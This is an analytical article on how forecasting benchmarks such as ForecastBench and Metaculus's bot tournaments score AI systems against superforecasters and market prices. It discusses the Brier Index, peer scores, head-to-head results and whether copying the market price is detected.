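ForecastBench's last step is to convert the average adjusted score to the Brier Index, (1 − √Brier score) × 100%. When Kučinskas and colleagues introduced the index in March 2026, the superforecasters' score of 0.086 became 70.6% and the best AI systems' 0.103 became 67.9%. A forecaster would get an index of 70.6% by giving 70.6% to every event that happened and 29.4% to every event that didn't. The figure doesn't mean that the superforecasters were right 70.6% of the time.

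On March 5, the institute withdrew its claim that the index is strictly proper, after two readers, Ege Erdil and Jérémy Andréoletti, pointed out the error. The incentive to exaggerate shrinks quickly as the number of questions grows. On a single question with a 70% chance, the best answer under the index is 100%. With ten independent questions that each have a 70% chance, the best answer to each is about 72%, and with 100 it is about 70.2%.

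The correction did not change the leaderboard's order, because the institute averages the scores before converting them. If it had converted each question's score before averaging, it would have ranked forecasters by the naive rule from the die example, and the order could have changed.

The conversion does change the size of the gaps. Improving a Brier score from 0.20 to 0.18 adds 2.3 index points, while improving it from 0.10 to 0.08 adds 3.3. The conversion also turns straight trend lines into curves, which changes projections. When the institute fitted a straight line to the Brier scores, it projected that AI systems would catch up with superforecasters in March 2027. When it fitted one to the same results on the index, it got May 2027. It announced likely parity in July 2026, well before either date but inside both 95% intervals.

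### An index that fell while the forecasts stayed the same

The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, even though they had made no forecasts since July 2024.

Dominus traced the fall to the average difficulty that the procedure adds back at the end. On the superforecasters' 57 resolved market questions, their raw Brier score is 0.0830 and the market's is 0.1003, so their score is −0.0173 before the average is added back. That score is fixed, but the average difficulty covers all the resolved market questions on ForecastBench, and it rose by 37% in four months as harder questions resolved.

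The table shows how this affected the comparison with the best AI system on market questions. The April indices come from *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work. The last row undoes the conversion.

| Market questions | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average difficulty | 0.056 | 0.077 |
| Superforecasters' index | 80.3 | 75.6 |
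| Best AI system's index | 75.8 | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters' Brier score minus the market's | −0.017 | −0.017 |
| Best AI system's Brier score minus the market's | +0.002 | −0.022 |

The index makes it look as though the humans got much worse and the AI systems barely improved. In fact the humans stayed where they were, and the best AI score went from slightly worse than the market price to clearly better. On April's scale, the August leader, from the company Cassi AI, would have had an index of about 81.5. (The best of many entries will be partly lucky, so some of the improvement may not be real.)

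Ratios are unreliable for the same reason. Good Judgment converted the April indices back to Brier scores of 0.039 and 0.059 and concluded that the AI system's error was about 50% larger. With August's average difficulty, the same two sets of forecasts would score 0.060 and 0.079, and the error would be only 33% larger. The difference of 0.020 is the same in both months. Differences in adjusted scores are therefore better for following progress over time, and indices should be compared only if they come from the same day.

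### Have AI systems reached parity with superforecasters?

On July 16, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced likely parity between AI systems and superforecasters. Cassi's system was then the top AI entry, and for the first time an AI system ranked above the superforecasters on market questions. On the preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters.

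The institute tested whether each system differed from the superforecasters in overall accuracy. The one-sided p-value was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. A p-value of 0.41 means that two equally good forecasters would show a gap at least this large, in the same direction, 41% of the time. It doesn't show that Cassi and the superforecasters are equally accurate. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, interprets "parity" as meaning only that the two are statistically indistinguishable, but agrees that AI systems are now close.

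On the market half, Cassi leads the superforecasters by 0.005, but combining Dominus's intervals for the two gives a margin of error of about 0.024 either way. The superforecasters could still be ahead by as much as they were in April, or behind by nearly 0.03. Most AI systems have answered far more questions, but the comparison remains uncertain because the superforecasters answered only 57.

Good Judgment replied eight days later with *Not So Fast*. Its main complaint is that the institute compares AI systems that keep improving with humans who forecast once, two years ago, working largely alone and hardly updating. According to the company's April post, about eight superforecasters answered each question on average, compared with 16 or more on even its smallest commercial jobs, and they had many questions to answer in little time. The company also cites randomised trials in which teams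 did better than individuals.

Adjusting for difficulty cannot resolve this objection, because it corrects for the questions and not for the conditions in which people worked. The claim is therefore about how superforecasters performed in July 2024, which may be well below what they can do. On the other hand, the human entry on the leaderboard is the median of several forecasters, and a reader of the institute's October 2025 post objected that the median of a crowd usually beats its individual members. A single superforecaster would probably have scored worse. This matters less in a comparison with Cassi, whose system combines several models, than in one with a single language model.

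Good Judgment also argues that the dataset questions are no longer the same test. The superforecasters saw the templates for the first time in 2024, while developers have since been able to study the templates, the data sources and the results of earlier rounds. This is a good point, given how well Kevin Murphy's nine base rates did without using any information about the individual questions. In the fixed-effects model, that familiarity would appear as skill. The institute partly agrees. It thinks the dataset questions may favour AI systems because they involve looking up data and working out base rates, and it puts more weight on the market questions.

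The company doubts that those questions are so different. Two of the institute's examples were whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A sports database could settle the first, and a climate record could settle the second. The company also suspects that the top systems get much of their accuracy by copying market prices.

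As outside evidence, Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* test on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions since November 2024, in which an AI system only matched the market. Good Judgment says Superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Before the September 2025 meeting, they put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI system fell below 90% before recovering. The sample is small, because the Fed meets only eight times a year, and it covers one narrow subject. A correct forecast of 100% also scores only slightly better than one of 92%.

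Metaculus offers a more direct comparison because its professional forecasters and bots answer the same questions, so no chain of models has to connect them. Good Judgment cited the professionals' lead over the bots "by a large margin". The lead was large in 2025, reaching 20 points per question in the second quarter, but by summer 2026 it had fallen to the 0.26 points mentioned earlier, for which Wilson gives a p-value of 0.935. These comparisons also set a team of ten against a team of ten, which avoids comparing a crowd with a single forecaster. Individually, four of the ten professionals still finished above every bot.

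Metaculus's professionals and the forecasters ForecastBench tested are different groups, and they answered different questions. Still, neither benchmark finds a clear gap between the best AI systems and very good human forecasters, even though their methods are quite different. In the benchmark with shared questions, the gap shrank from large to negligible in about a year. The institute's claim therefore looks reasonable as a statement about parity, but stronger versions have less support. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* said in November 2026 that AI forecasters "equal or beat" top humans on questions such as ForecastBench's, although the institute had said that its results fit parity better than an AI lead.

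If humans and AI systems answer the same questions again, raw Brier scores will be enough to rank them. In July the institute promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, along with updated dataset questions, but by early December it had published no results from the round. Good Judgment expects little from another round like the last one, which it says would only "reset the clock". The company would prefer an open competition in which decision-makers choose the questions and forecasters can update their answers as news comes in.

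## What does a score relative to other forecasters measure?

A relative score measures how much better a forecaster did than other forecasters on the same questions. Difficulty that affects everyone equally cancels out, so there is no need to estimate it the way ForecastBench does. The drawback is that a bot can gain points because its rivals are bad, or lose them because its rivals improve, without changing any of its forecasts.

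### The peer score

Metaculus ranks bots by peer score, which is the forecaster's log score minus the average log score of everyone else on the question, multiplied by 100. If there are *N* forecasters and *p*ᵢ is the probability that forecaster *i* gave to what actually happened, then:

Peer scoreᵢ = 100 × [ln *p*ᵢ − Σ ln *p*ⱼ / (*N* − 1)]

The sum runs over every forecaster except *i*. Suppose three bots give "yes" a probability of 1%, 5% and 20%. If the question resolves "no", the 1% bot gave the outcome 99% and its rivals gave it 95% and 80%, so its peer score is:

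100 × [ln 0.99 − (ln 0.95 + ln 0.80) / 2] = 100 × (−0.010 + 0.137) = +12.7

| Forecast of "yes" | Log score if "no" | Peer score if "no" | Log score if "yes" | Peer score if "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.010 | +12.7 | −4.605 | −230.3 |
| 5% | −0.051 | +6.5 | −2.996 | +11.2 |
| 20% | −0.223 | −19.2 | −1.609 | +219.1 |
| **Sum of peer scores** | | **0** | | **0** |

Peer scores on a question always sum to zero, because whatever one bot gains on another, the other loses.

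The 5% bot gains points whether the question resolves "yes" or "no". Averaging its rivals' log scores is like scoring a single opponent that gives 4.5% to "yes" and 89% to "no". These probabilities add up to only about 93%, so a forecaster in the middle can beat the opponent on both outcomes. This helps explain why Metaculus's Community Prediction, a median of everyone's forecasts that gives more weight to recent ones, has an average peer score of 14.8. Metaculus also points out that the median is less noisy and less biased than most individual forecasts.

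### Low forecasts on a skewed question set

The three bots' average scores depend on how often questions like this one resolve "yes":

| Forecast of "yes" | Average peer score, 1% yes | Average peer score, 4% yes | Average peer score, 10% yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +10.3 | +3.0 | −11.6 |
| 5% | +6.6 | +6.7 | +7.0 |
| 20% | −16.9 | −9.7 | +4.6 |

The 1% bot gains points on average whenever fewer than about 5.2% of the questions resolve "yes". At a base rate of 4%, its forecast is a quarter of the true rate, but it still gains points because the 20% bot's forecast is five times the true rate.

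A constant forecast can therefore do well against rivals whose probabilities for "yes" are too high on average, even if those rivals are much better at separating events that happen from events that don't. The cautious forecaster from the earlier example gives 60% to every event that happens and 25% to every event that doesn't. If 5% of the answers are "yes", a bot that answers 5% to every question would average +10.0 peer points against a field of such forecasters. By comparison, the ten best bots in Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament averaged between 13 and 19 points against their rivals.

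A constant forecast outscores other forecasters only when their bias toward "yes" worsens their scores by more than their knowledge improves them. The models that Bosse and colleagues tested overestimated the probability of "yes", but they still had better Brier scores than a constant forecast at the base rate.

The base rate also affects how much a constant forecast can gain. In the second-quarter 2025 tournament, 80% of the binary questions resolved "no", and always forecasting the base rate would have averaged +19.3 against rivals that always answered 50%. In spring 2026, 67% resolved "no", and the same strategy would have averaged only +5.9.

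Real rivals are much better than that, and many already lean towards "no". Metaculus enters dozens of its own bots, which made up more than a third of the spring field. In its standard prompt, Metaculus tells them that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. A constant low forecast therefore gains less against these bots.

### Shared difficulty

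The peer score corrects for difficulty better than the Baseline score, which compares each forecaster with a fixed forecast of 50%. A perfect forecaster has an expected Baseline score of 0 on a question with a true probability of 50% and a score of 100 on an event that is certain to happen. Bots' Baseline scores fell between the third and fourth quarters of 2024, which Metaculus attributed to its decision to ask more uncertain questions. Metaculus regarded peer scores as "relatively immune" to such changes.

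Peer scores still depend somewhat on question difficulty, because difficulty affects how far forecasts differ. If every bot gives 1% to a question, they all get a peer score of zero on it. Adding 100 such questions to a set of 100 halves every bot's average peer score without changing the ranking, so averages from two tournaments are hard to compare even if the same bots enter both.

One terrible forecast can also raise everyone else's score. Suppose 99 bots answer 50% and another assigns 0.1% to the outcome that occurs. That bot gets −621 and the others get +6.3 each, which looks like skill but comes entirely from the one bad forecast. The 99 bots gain no advantage over one another, because peer scores rank forecasters exactly as log scores do when everyone answers every question.

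### Spot scores and head-to-head scores

On its main site, Metaculus averages peer scores over the time a question is open. A forecaster gets 0 for the period before its first forecast, and each forecast counts until the forecaster changes it. Someone who joins halfway through and stays 20 points ahead of the others ends up with +10.

If a question resolves early, the score for the remaining time is 0. Without this rule, a forecaster could exploit a question such as "Will a new human land on the Moon before 2030?" Only a "yes" can end that question early, so the best strategy would be to forecast nearly 100% at first and lower the forecast later.

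A spot score avoids these complications by using only the forecast in place at one moment. Metaculus uses spot peer scores in its bot tournaments, based on the forecasts in place when each question closes. In spring 2026, bots had only an hour and a half to answer each question, so there was little time to average over.

A head-to-head score is a spot peer score with only two participants. If a bot team gives "yes" a probability of *b* and a team of professionals gives it *h*, the bots' score is:

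100 × ln(*b* / *h*) if the question resolves "yes"

100 × ln((1 − *b*) / (1 − *h*)) if it resolves "no"

On binary questions, Metaculus uses the median of a team's forecasts. The professionals' score is the bots' score with the sign reversed.

Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI* lists some of the bots' biggest wins. When asked whether Elon Musk would attend the 2025 Super Bowl, the professionals gave 78% and the bots 20%. Musk didn't attend, so those forecasts earn the bots 129 points. Another question was whether a Metaculus bot would finish in the top 100 of a forecasting contest in early 2025. The professionals checked the standings, saw two bots ranked 277th and 299th, and gave 0.7%. The bots failed to find their own rank, were optimistic about AI progress, and gave 81%.

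The answer was "yes", so the bots gained about 475 points on a question where the professionals had better information. On a set of 100 questions, that one result would move the average by nearly five points. A head-to-head average therefore needs a margin of error, and it is a poor guide to who understood any particular question.

### The older Relative score

The Relative score compared each forecaster with the median of the other forecasts instead of their average log score. It was the logarithm of *p*/*m*, where *p* is the probability the forecaster assigned to the actual outcome and *m* is the median forecast's probability for that outcome. Metaculus began replacing the Relative score with the peer score in late 2023.

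Metaculus's FAQ on scores doesn't explain the change, but the Relative score has a drawback. The median is hard to beat, so a forecaster who is better than most others can still have a negative total. Relative scores also don't sum to zero. Using natural logarithms and multiplying by 100, the three bots in the earlier example would score −253, −74 and +190 on a "yes", a total of −137. The 5% bot would lose 74 points, although its peer score on the same question is +11.

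In March 2024, Metaculus also changed how it divides prizes. A forecaster's share had grown exponentially with its total Relative score. It now grows with the square of its total peer score. Squaring still rewards risk somewhat. If a bot expects a total of 1,000 points, a gamble that adds a standard deviation of 300 without changing the expected total raises the expected square by 9%. Metaculus considers the scheme essentially proper when a tournament has enough independent questions.

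### A bot that fell behind without changing much

A peer score of zero means a forecaster did as well as the average of its rivals, so the level of accuracy it represents depends on how good those rivals are. If a bot has an average log score of −0.40 and its rivals average −0.45, its peer score is +5. If the bot averages −0.40 again the next season but its rivals improve to −0.35, its peer score falls to −5.

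Metaculus has kept some of its own bots running on old models with almost the same prompt. Metaculus reports how two of them ranked in the first four tournaments:

| Tournament | GPT-4o bot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet bot |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | 4th of 55 | 13th of 55 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | 17th of 44 | 42nd of 44 |
| First quarter 2025 | 44th of 45 | 34th of 45 |
| Second quarter 2025 | 82nd of 96 | 54th of 96 |

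The GPT-4o bot went from the top 10% to near the bottom in two quarters. If its skill stayed constant, the other bots must have become better. But the drop is limited evidence of a trend, because the Claude bot, whose model was just as old, fell to near the bottom one quarter earlier and then climbed back to about the middle.

Metaculus calls this only weak evidence of progress. OpenAI made small changes to GPT-4o during the period, and Metaculus changed the bot's news source and adjusted its prompt. From 2025, the bot also had to answer numeric and multiple-choice questions. Ranks are also a crude measure because a question without a forecast scores 0, so a newcomer that has not answered anything ranks above every bot with a negative total.

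The same bot can also score quite differently against different groups of bots in the same season. In spring 2026, Metaculus's GPT-5.1 bot averaged +11.3 points against Metaculus's other bots and ranked first among them. In the full tournament, which included outside developers' bots, it ranked 18th.

### Professionals against bots

Professional forecasters are a more stable comparison for the bots. Metaculus picks ten people with excellent records on its site and gives them a random sample of the tournament's questions. In spring 2026 they had three days for each question and could read one another's forecasts and comments. The bots answered in the last hour and a half of that period and could not see the professionals' forecasts. The professionals can therefore work as a team, but the bots may have more recent news.

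Metaculus chooses the bot team by ranking all the bots on questions the professionals did not answer and taking the top ten. If it ranked them on the questions that both groups answered, the team would include bots that had merely been lucky on those questions.

The table below shows the results of all six comparisons. The last column gives the probability the bots typically assigned to the actual outcome, as a share of the probability the professionals typically assigned to it. For numeric questions, it uses probability density instead.

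| Season | Bots' average head-to-head score | 95% interval | Bots' probability relative to professionals' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 89% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to +1.0 | 91% |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 84% |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 82% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to +2.4 | 99% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to +6.1 | 99.7% |

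The summer interval is calculated from the p-value Wilson reports. The summer average is closer to zero than the spring average, but its margin of error is much larger. The change between them is far too small to count as progress (*p* = 0.784).

The comparisons between bots and professionals use few questions. In the fourth quarter of 2024, Metaculus compared the teams on 96 of the tournament's 402 questions, and the bot "team" was a single bot. For the first quarter of 2025, Wilson and Bash report that the professionals answered 100 of 424 questions. The two groups shared 93 questions in the second quarter and 99 in spring 2026. Metaculus also ran a bot tournament in fall 2025, but the series has no comparison with professionals for it.

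The intervals in the first four rows overlap so much that the true gap could have been about 15 points throughout, so these rows don't show that bots were getting worse. The questions also changed. The 2024 comparisons used only binary questions, and the 2025 ones added numeric and multiple-choice questions, where the bots did especially badly. In the second quarter of 2025 they scored −14.8 on binary questions, −23.2 on numeric ones and −32.9 on multiple-choice ones. Metaculus adds that the professionals may have improved as they learned to work together.

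The narrowing between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026 is much better supported. It is about four times its standard error, and very little of it comes from the change in question types. With the spring mix of questions, the bots' 2025 scores would have averaged −18.7 instead of −20.0.

The bots almost certainly did better relative to the professionals in spring, even if the spring questions left less room for disagreement. The intervals imply that the standard deviation of the score on a single question fell from about 42 points to about 18, so the two teams' forecasts were much closer together. If the new questions had shrunk every difference in that proportion, the bots' average would have gone from −20.0 to about −8.7, which is still well outside the spring interval.

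Even when average scores are nearly tied, results can differ by type of question. In spring 2026, the bots scored −2.5 on binary questions and +3.5 on numeric ones, though both samples were small. Some bot makers had also found a way to raise numeric scores without forecasting better. When the answer had to be a whole number, such as Airbus's aircraft deliveries in a month, they put all the probability in narrow spikes at the whole numbers. Spikes that cover a tenth of the range have ten times the density, which adds 230 points. People using the website could not easily draw such a forecast. When Metaculus discovers the problem, it converts the question to a format that removes the advantage.

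The score also depends on which bots are in the team. In spring, the top bot alone scored −4.5 against the professionals, and teams of two to ten bots scored about −2. Adding weaker bots eventually lowered the team's score, and in summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1. The near-zero results therefore describe a team of the best custom bots, and most individual bots do considerably worse.

### Models from different dates on one scale

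FutureEval's model leaderboard covers the models that Metaculus runs itself with a fixed prompt and usually the same news search. Metaculus compares the models through head-to-head scores and combines the results into one skill score for each model. It sets GPT-4o's score to 0 so that the zero point doesn't shift when new models are added.

Two models don't need to have answered the same questions to be compared. In the simplest case, if one model beats GPT-4o by 8 points on the questions they share, and a later model beats that one by 5 points on other questions, the later model gets a skill score of 13. ForecastBench also links models through chains of shared questions, but here each comparison uses the difference in log scores on a single question, so there is no need to estimate difficulty separately.

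The leaderboard uses only forecasts made within a year of a model's first forecast. Like ForecastBench's one-year limit, this reduces the effect of ageing training data, but it also makes the scale depend on longer chains of comparisons between models. GPT-4o was already competing in the third quarter of 2024, so its year ended before Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. Opus's distance from zero therefore depends entirely on comparisons through the models in between.

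In a June 2026 copy of the leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.5 led the models with 19.5, followed by Gemini 3 Pro with 18.0 and GPT-5.1 with 16.1. These figures are not comparable with tournament scores. The same GPT-5.1 bot averaged 11.3 against Metaculus's other bots in spring, and much of the difference between 16.1 and 11.3 comes from the scales' different zero points.

Two higher scores on the leaderboard, 36.0 and 22.4, presumably belong to the professionals and the Metaculus community, respectively. If so, the professionals were about 16 points ahead of the best model at a time when the tournament showed almost no gap. Both results can be right because the leaderboard tests single models with a plain prompt, while the tournament uses a team of ten custom bots. The leaderboard's human baselines also include every question that both people and bots have answered since the first model started,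 so they change slowly and still reflect old results.

Metaculus fits a trend to the best models' scores by release date to predict when models will overtake people. At FutureEval's launch in February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI systems could pass the site's community by April 2026 and the professionals by mid-2027. That projection is about models on the leaderboard, so the near-ties between teams in spring and summer do not show whether it was right.

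## Does scoring against the market price expose a forecaster that copies it?

A forecaster that copies the market price scores exactly zero relative to the market, which shows that it has added nothing. But if all forecasters answered the same questions, subtracting the market's score from each of theirs doesn't change the ranking, so the copier still finishes above every forecaster that is less accurate than the market.

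A forecaster that copies the market price usually ranks high, because no other strategy that requires no knowledge of the subject does as well on market questions. On Kevin Murphy's market questions, for example, the price's Brier score was less than a third of the base-rate forecast's.

### How much a copied price is worth

In October 2025, GPT-4.5 had the best score of any language model on ForecastBench's market questions, although several newer models had taken part. Bastani and colleagues found that its forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt. Of its 122 forecasts, 26 matched the price exactly, and the median difference from the price was half a percentage point. Copying also made progress look slower. On market questions, the best models' Brier scores improved by 0.015 a year on the leaderboard where prompts include the price, compared with 0.036 on the one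 where they don't.

ForecastBench runs its own baseline models with and without the market price on identical questions, and Dominus compared 2,916 such pairs of forecasts from 30 runs. Providing the price raised the Brier Index in 29 of the 30 runs, by a median of 15.7 points. The typical score was 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so the models lowered their scores by adjusting it. If the prices were accurate probabilities, a loss of that size means the models' forecasts typically differed from the prices by about 13 percentage points.

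A model that can search may improve on the price. *AIA Forecaster* reports Brier scores for a system from the investment firm Bridgewater on 76 of ForecastBench's market questions:

| | Without the price | With the price |
|---|---|---|
| Model without search | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Model with search | 0.085 | 0.075 |

The market price alone scored 0.096. Without search, the model did worse than the price even when it was given the price. With search, the model beat the price without seeing it, and did better still when given the price too. Giving the price to the model without search closed 42% of the gap to the model with search, so a benchmark that supplies prices can make a model that researches poorly look much closer to one that researches well.

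Models that rely on memory alone forecast much less accurately than the market. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), individual models answered 208 questions from Manifold. Their Brier scores were 1.6 to 2.6 times as high as that of the market price on the date their training data ended.

Conference slides from ForecastBench (2025) describe a rule that rewarded copying even more. Until a market question resolved, the benchmark scored each forecast *f* against the current crowd forecast (the market price, *m*) instead of the outcome. The Brier score was then (*f* − *m*)², so a forecaster that copied the latest price would get a perfect score until the price moved.

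### Why subtracting the price leaves the order unchanged

Suppose forecasters A and B both answer the same *N* questions. Let *A*ᵢ and *B*ᵢ be their Brier scores on question *i*, and let *c*ᵢ be any amount that depends on the question but not on the forecaster. After subtracting *c*ᵢ from both scores, the difference between their averages is:

Σ(*A*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ)/*N* − Σ(*B*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ)/*N* = Σ*A*ᵢ/*N* − Σ*B*ᵢ/*N*

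The *c*ᵢ terms cancel, so the gap between A and B is the same as before, and so is the ranking of any larger group. This holds whether *c*ᵢ is the market price's score, a base-rate forecast's score or the field's average score.

For example, take four questions with market prices of 90%, 20%, 60% and 5%, of which only the first resolves "yes". A copier submits the prices, while an expert and a beginner each do their own research:

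| Forecaster | Forecasts | Average Brier score | Minus the price's score | Minus the base-rate forecast's score | Minus the field's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 80%, 30%, 40%, 10% | 0.0750 | −0.0281 | −0.1125 | −0.0294 |
| Copier | 90%, 20%, 60%, 5% | 0.1031 | 0 | −0.0844 | −0.0013 |
| Beginner | 70%, 40%, 50%, 20% | 0.1350 | +0.0319 | −0.0525 | +0.0306 |

The expert leads the copier by 0.0281 in every column, and the beginner is always last.

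In *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, the company Vaticinus Research checked this result on 25 rounds of ForecastBench data and found that the two rankings were identical in every round. In the July 2024 round, the price scored 0.069, better than all 130 combinations of model and prompt. The top combination by margin against the price was therefore the one that lost to it by the least, a version of GPT-4o with the price in its prompt. Of the top 15 combinations, 14 had the price in their prompts.

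Peer scores need one more step, because each forecaster's score is compared with the average of the *others*, which is slightly different for everyone. Let *L* be a forecaster's log score on a question, *n* the number of forecasters and *M* the average log score of all *n*, including this one. The others' average is (*nM* − *L*)/(*n* − 1), so:

*L* − (*nM* − *L*)/(*n* − 1) = *n*/(*n* − 1) × (*L* − *M*)

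*M* and the factor *n*/(*n* − 1) are the same for every forecaster, so if all *n* forecasters answer every question, peer scores rank them exactly as log scores do. In the earlier example with three bots, the factor is 1.5. When the answer was "no", the 1% bot's log score was 0.085 above the average of all three, and 1.5 × 0.085 gives 0.127, or +12.7 peer points.

The proof covers only subtraction. Weighting the questions differently can change the forecasters' ranking. For instance, dividing a forecaster's score on each question by the price's score before averaging gives the most weight to questions the market got nearly right. Prophet Arena instead gives less weight to questions that do little to distinguish between forecasters.

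When forecasters answer different questions, plain subtraction can also rank them differently from a fixed-effects model. In the earlier fixed-effects example, A scored 0.04 on the easy questions and B scored 0.16 on the hard ones. Suppose the market price scored 0.05 on the easy questions and 0.12 on the hard ones. Subtracting those amounts gives A −0.01 and B +0.04, so A leads. But a fixed-effects model compares each of them with C, who answered both groups, and still puts B ahead by 0.02.

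The fixed-effects model gives the same result because subtracting *c*ᵢ from every score on question *i* lowers that question's effect by *c*ᵢ and leaves the errors unchanged. The best-fitting forecaster effects therefore stay the same, apart from a shift common to all of them. ForecastBench's tournament leaderboard, which uses plain subtraction for market questions, lacks this protection.

### The copier's score

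Subtracting the market price's score does move the zero point, so a forecaster that copies the price gets zero, and anyone with a worse score would have done better to copy. On an ordinary leaderboard, a Brier Index of 70 looks respectable, and readers can't see that copying earns slightly more.

A score exposes a copier only if its baseline is the price itself. Peer scores set zero at the field's average, so a copier can score well above zero. For example, a bot that copied Metaculus's Community Prediction would look skilled.

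Dominus calculated what a forecaster that copies the market price in its prompt would score on ForecastBench for August 11, 2026. The market price on the day forecasts were due had an adjusted score of 0.0769. The price in the prompts is ten days older, and it scored 0.0076 worse on the questions where Dominus had both prices. Adding this difference gives the copier a score of 0.0845, or 70.9 on the index, compared with 72.3 for a forecaster that looks up the price on the due date.

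Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no better than 70.9, and 239 scored no better than 72.3. The superforecasters scored 75.6, and Cassi's best entry scored 76.6.

Dominus also tested 527 entries against the market, resampling each entry's questions 2,000 times to see how much its average could vary by chance. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market, and none was significantly better.

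The test used the price from the due date, although Dominus describes it as a comparison with the older price that the entries saw. An entry that perfectly copied the price in its prompt would trail the due-date price by about 0.0076 and might count as significantly worse. So probably fewer than 442 entries would have gained by copying the price they saw, though the count of 204 on the leaderboard shows that the number is still large.

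Cassi's May 2026 entry and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market. Cassi was ahead by 0.022 (*p* = 0.004) and the superforecasters by 0.017 (*p* = 0.017). These *p*-values are uncorrected, and luck alone should produce about two such results among the roughly 90 entries that weren't clearly worse than the market.

Dominus argues that the uncorrected figures are fair for the superforecasters and Cassi because other people had singled them out beforehand. This argument works for the superforecasters, who are the benchmark's main human comparison. It is weaker for Cassi, because the Forecasting Research Institute drew attention to the company after its system had overtaken the superforecasters on market questions, a result based on largely the same data.

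The results from Kevin Murphy's system are also inconclusive. It beat the market price by 2.3 index points overall, but it was 5.1 points ahead in one round and 0.1 behind in the other.

The copier's score must be recalculated whenever the mix of resolved questions changes. Copying the due-date price would have earned 76.3 in April, four points more than in August. A score near the copier's also doesn't prove copying, because many market questions are nearly settled and independent forecasters often agree on those. In several anonymous entries near the top of the leaderboard, 41% to 67% of the forecasts were within half a percentage point of the price, but the teams haven't published their prompts. The superforecasters saw the prices too, and one of them wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right.

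### Information that the price lacks

A forecaster can score zero relative to the market price without copying it, because it might gain on some questions where the market is wrong and lose the same amount on others. Averaging its forecasts with the price could then produce better forecasts than either.

Let *F* and *M* be the average Brier scores of the forecaster and the price, and let *D* be the average squared gap between their forecasts. If the combined forecast gives the forecaster a weight of *w* and the price the rest, then:

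Combined Brier score = *wF* + (1 − *w*)*M* − *w*(1 − *w*)*D*

For a copier, *F* equals *M* and *D* is zero, so the combined score is *M* whatever the weight. If a forecaster is worse than the market, the combined score can still be better than *M*, provided the two disagree enough that (1 − *w*)*D* is larger than *F* − *M*.

*AIA Forecaster* gives an example from 1,610 questions about heavily traded markets. The price scored 0.111 and the AI system 0.126. A mixture with about a third of the weight on the AI scored 0.106. Relative to the price, the system looks 0.015 worse than a copier, but it improved the market's forecast and a copier can't. By the formula, its forecasts must typically have differed from the price by about 20 percentage points. (The evidence is thinner than it looks, because the questions come from only 322 markets, each at five dates.)

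Vaticinus Research used a similar measure with the log score. It fitted a formula that predicts outcomes from the price alone, then added a forecaster's probabilities to the formula and measured how much the average log score improved. Even adding random numbers improves the fit slightly, by about 1/(2*N*) on *N* questions, so the company subtracted that amount.

Over 25 rounds from July 2024 to May 2026, language models added an average of 0.0012 per question, with no upward trend. Individual superforecasters added 0.091. The superforecasters' information raised the probability assigned to the actual outcome by about 10%, and the models' information raised it by about 0.1%. In 46 pairs of runs with and without the market price, seeing the price moved the models' forecasts closer to it and improved their Brier scores, but the models still added almost no information of their own.

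The company develops forecasting systems, so it has a commercial interest in showing that standard models can be improved on. The human figure comes from a single round in which 23 superforecasters each answered about 28 market questions. When the company compared both groups on the same 56 questions, the gap was 0.087, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.177.

Part of that gap may come from the age of the price. In the preprint, the price scored 0.131 on those 56 questions, while Dominus found that the due-date price scored 0.100 on 57 questions from the same round. The preprint apparently used the older price from the prompts. If so, the superforecasters had up to ten days of news that the price didn't reflect and most of the models couldn't look up. Their median forecast beat the older price by 0.044 but the newer one by only 0.017.

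The result for models is also weak evidence about the best AI systems, because most of the data comes from models with simple prompts. Systems from outside teams, many of which do their own research, added 0.0040, but that average fell to about zero without their best round. The measure is too noisy to rank individual forecasters. When the company split the questions in half, the rankings from the two halves had a correlation of 0.09, compared with 0.87 for the Brier score.

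Betting is another test that a forecaster can't pass by copying the market price, because it has a reason to bet only when its forecast differs from that price. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the AI company FutureSearch bets on the prediction exchange Kalshi when its system's forecast differs from the market price. Its $100,000 portfolio grew by 6% between June and September 2026. That is encouraging, but one portfolio's gain over one summer could easily be luck.

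### Hiding the price

The most direct remedy is to hide the crowd's forecast, as Metaculus did from human forecasters. Metaculus (2022) calculated that a bot copying the community median would have finished first in its Trade Signal Tournament and won about 15% of the prize money. Ten friends running the same bot would almost certainly have won most of it. The bot's score relative to the median would have been zero, because ln(*m*/*m*) = 0. But the median was so hard to beat that zero would have been enough to win, especially as the prizes also rewarded forecasting for as long as a question was open.

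Since November 2021, Metaculus has hidden the median forecast at the start of tournament questions. A bot can still answer 50% until the median appears and then copy it. But Metaculus estimated that such a bot would have finished in the bottom half of two earlier tournaments if the median had been hidden for 20% to 30% of each question's duration. Hiding it throughout would work better, but Metaculus also wants to give the public its best forecast while a question is open.

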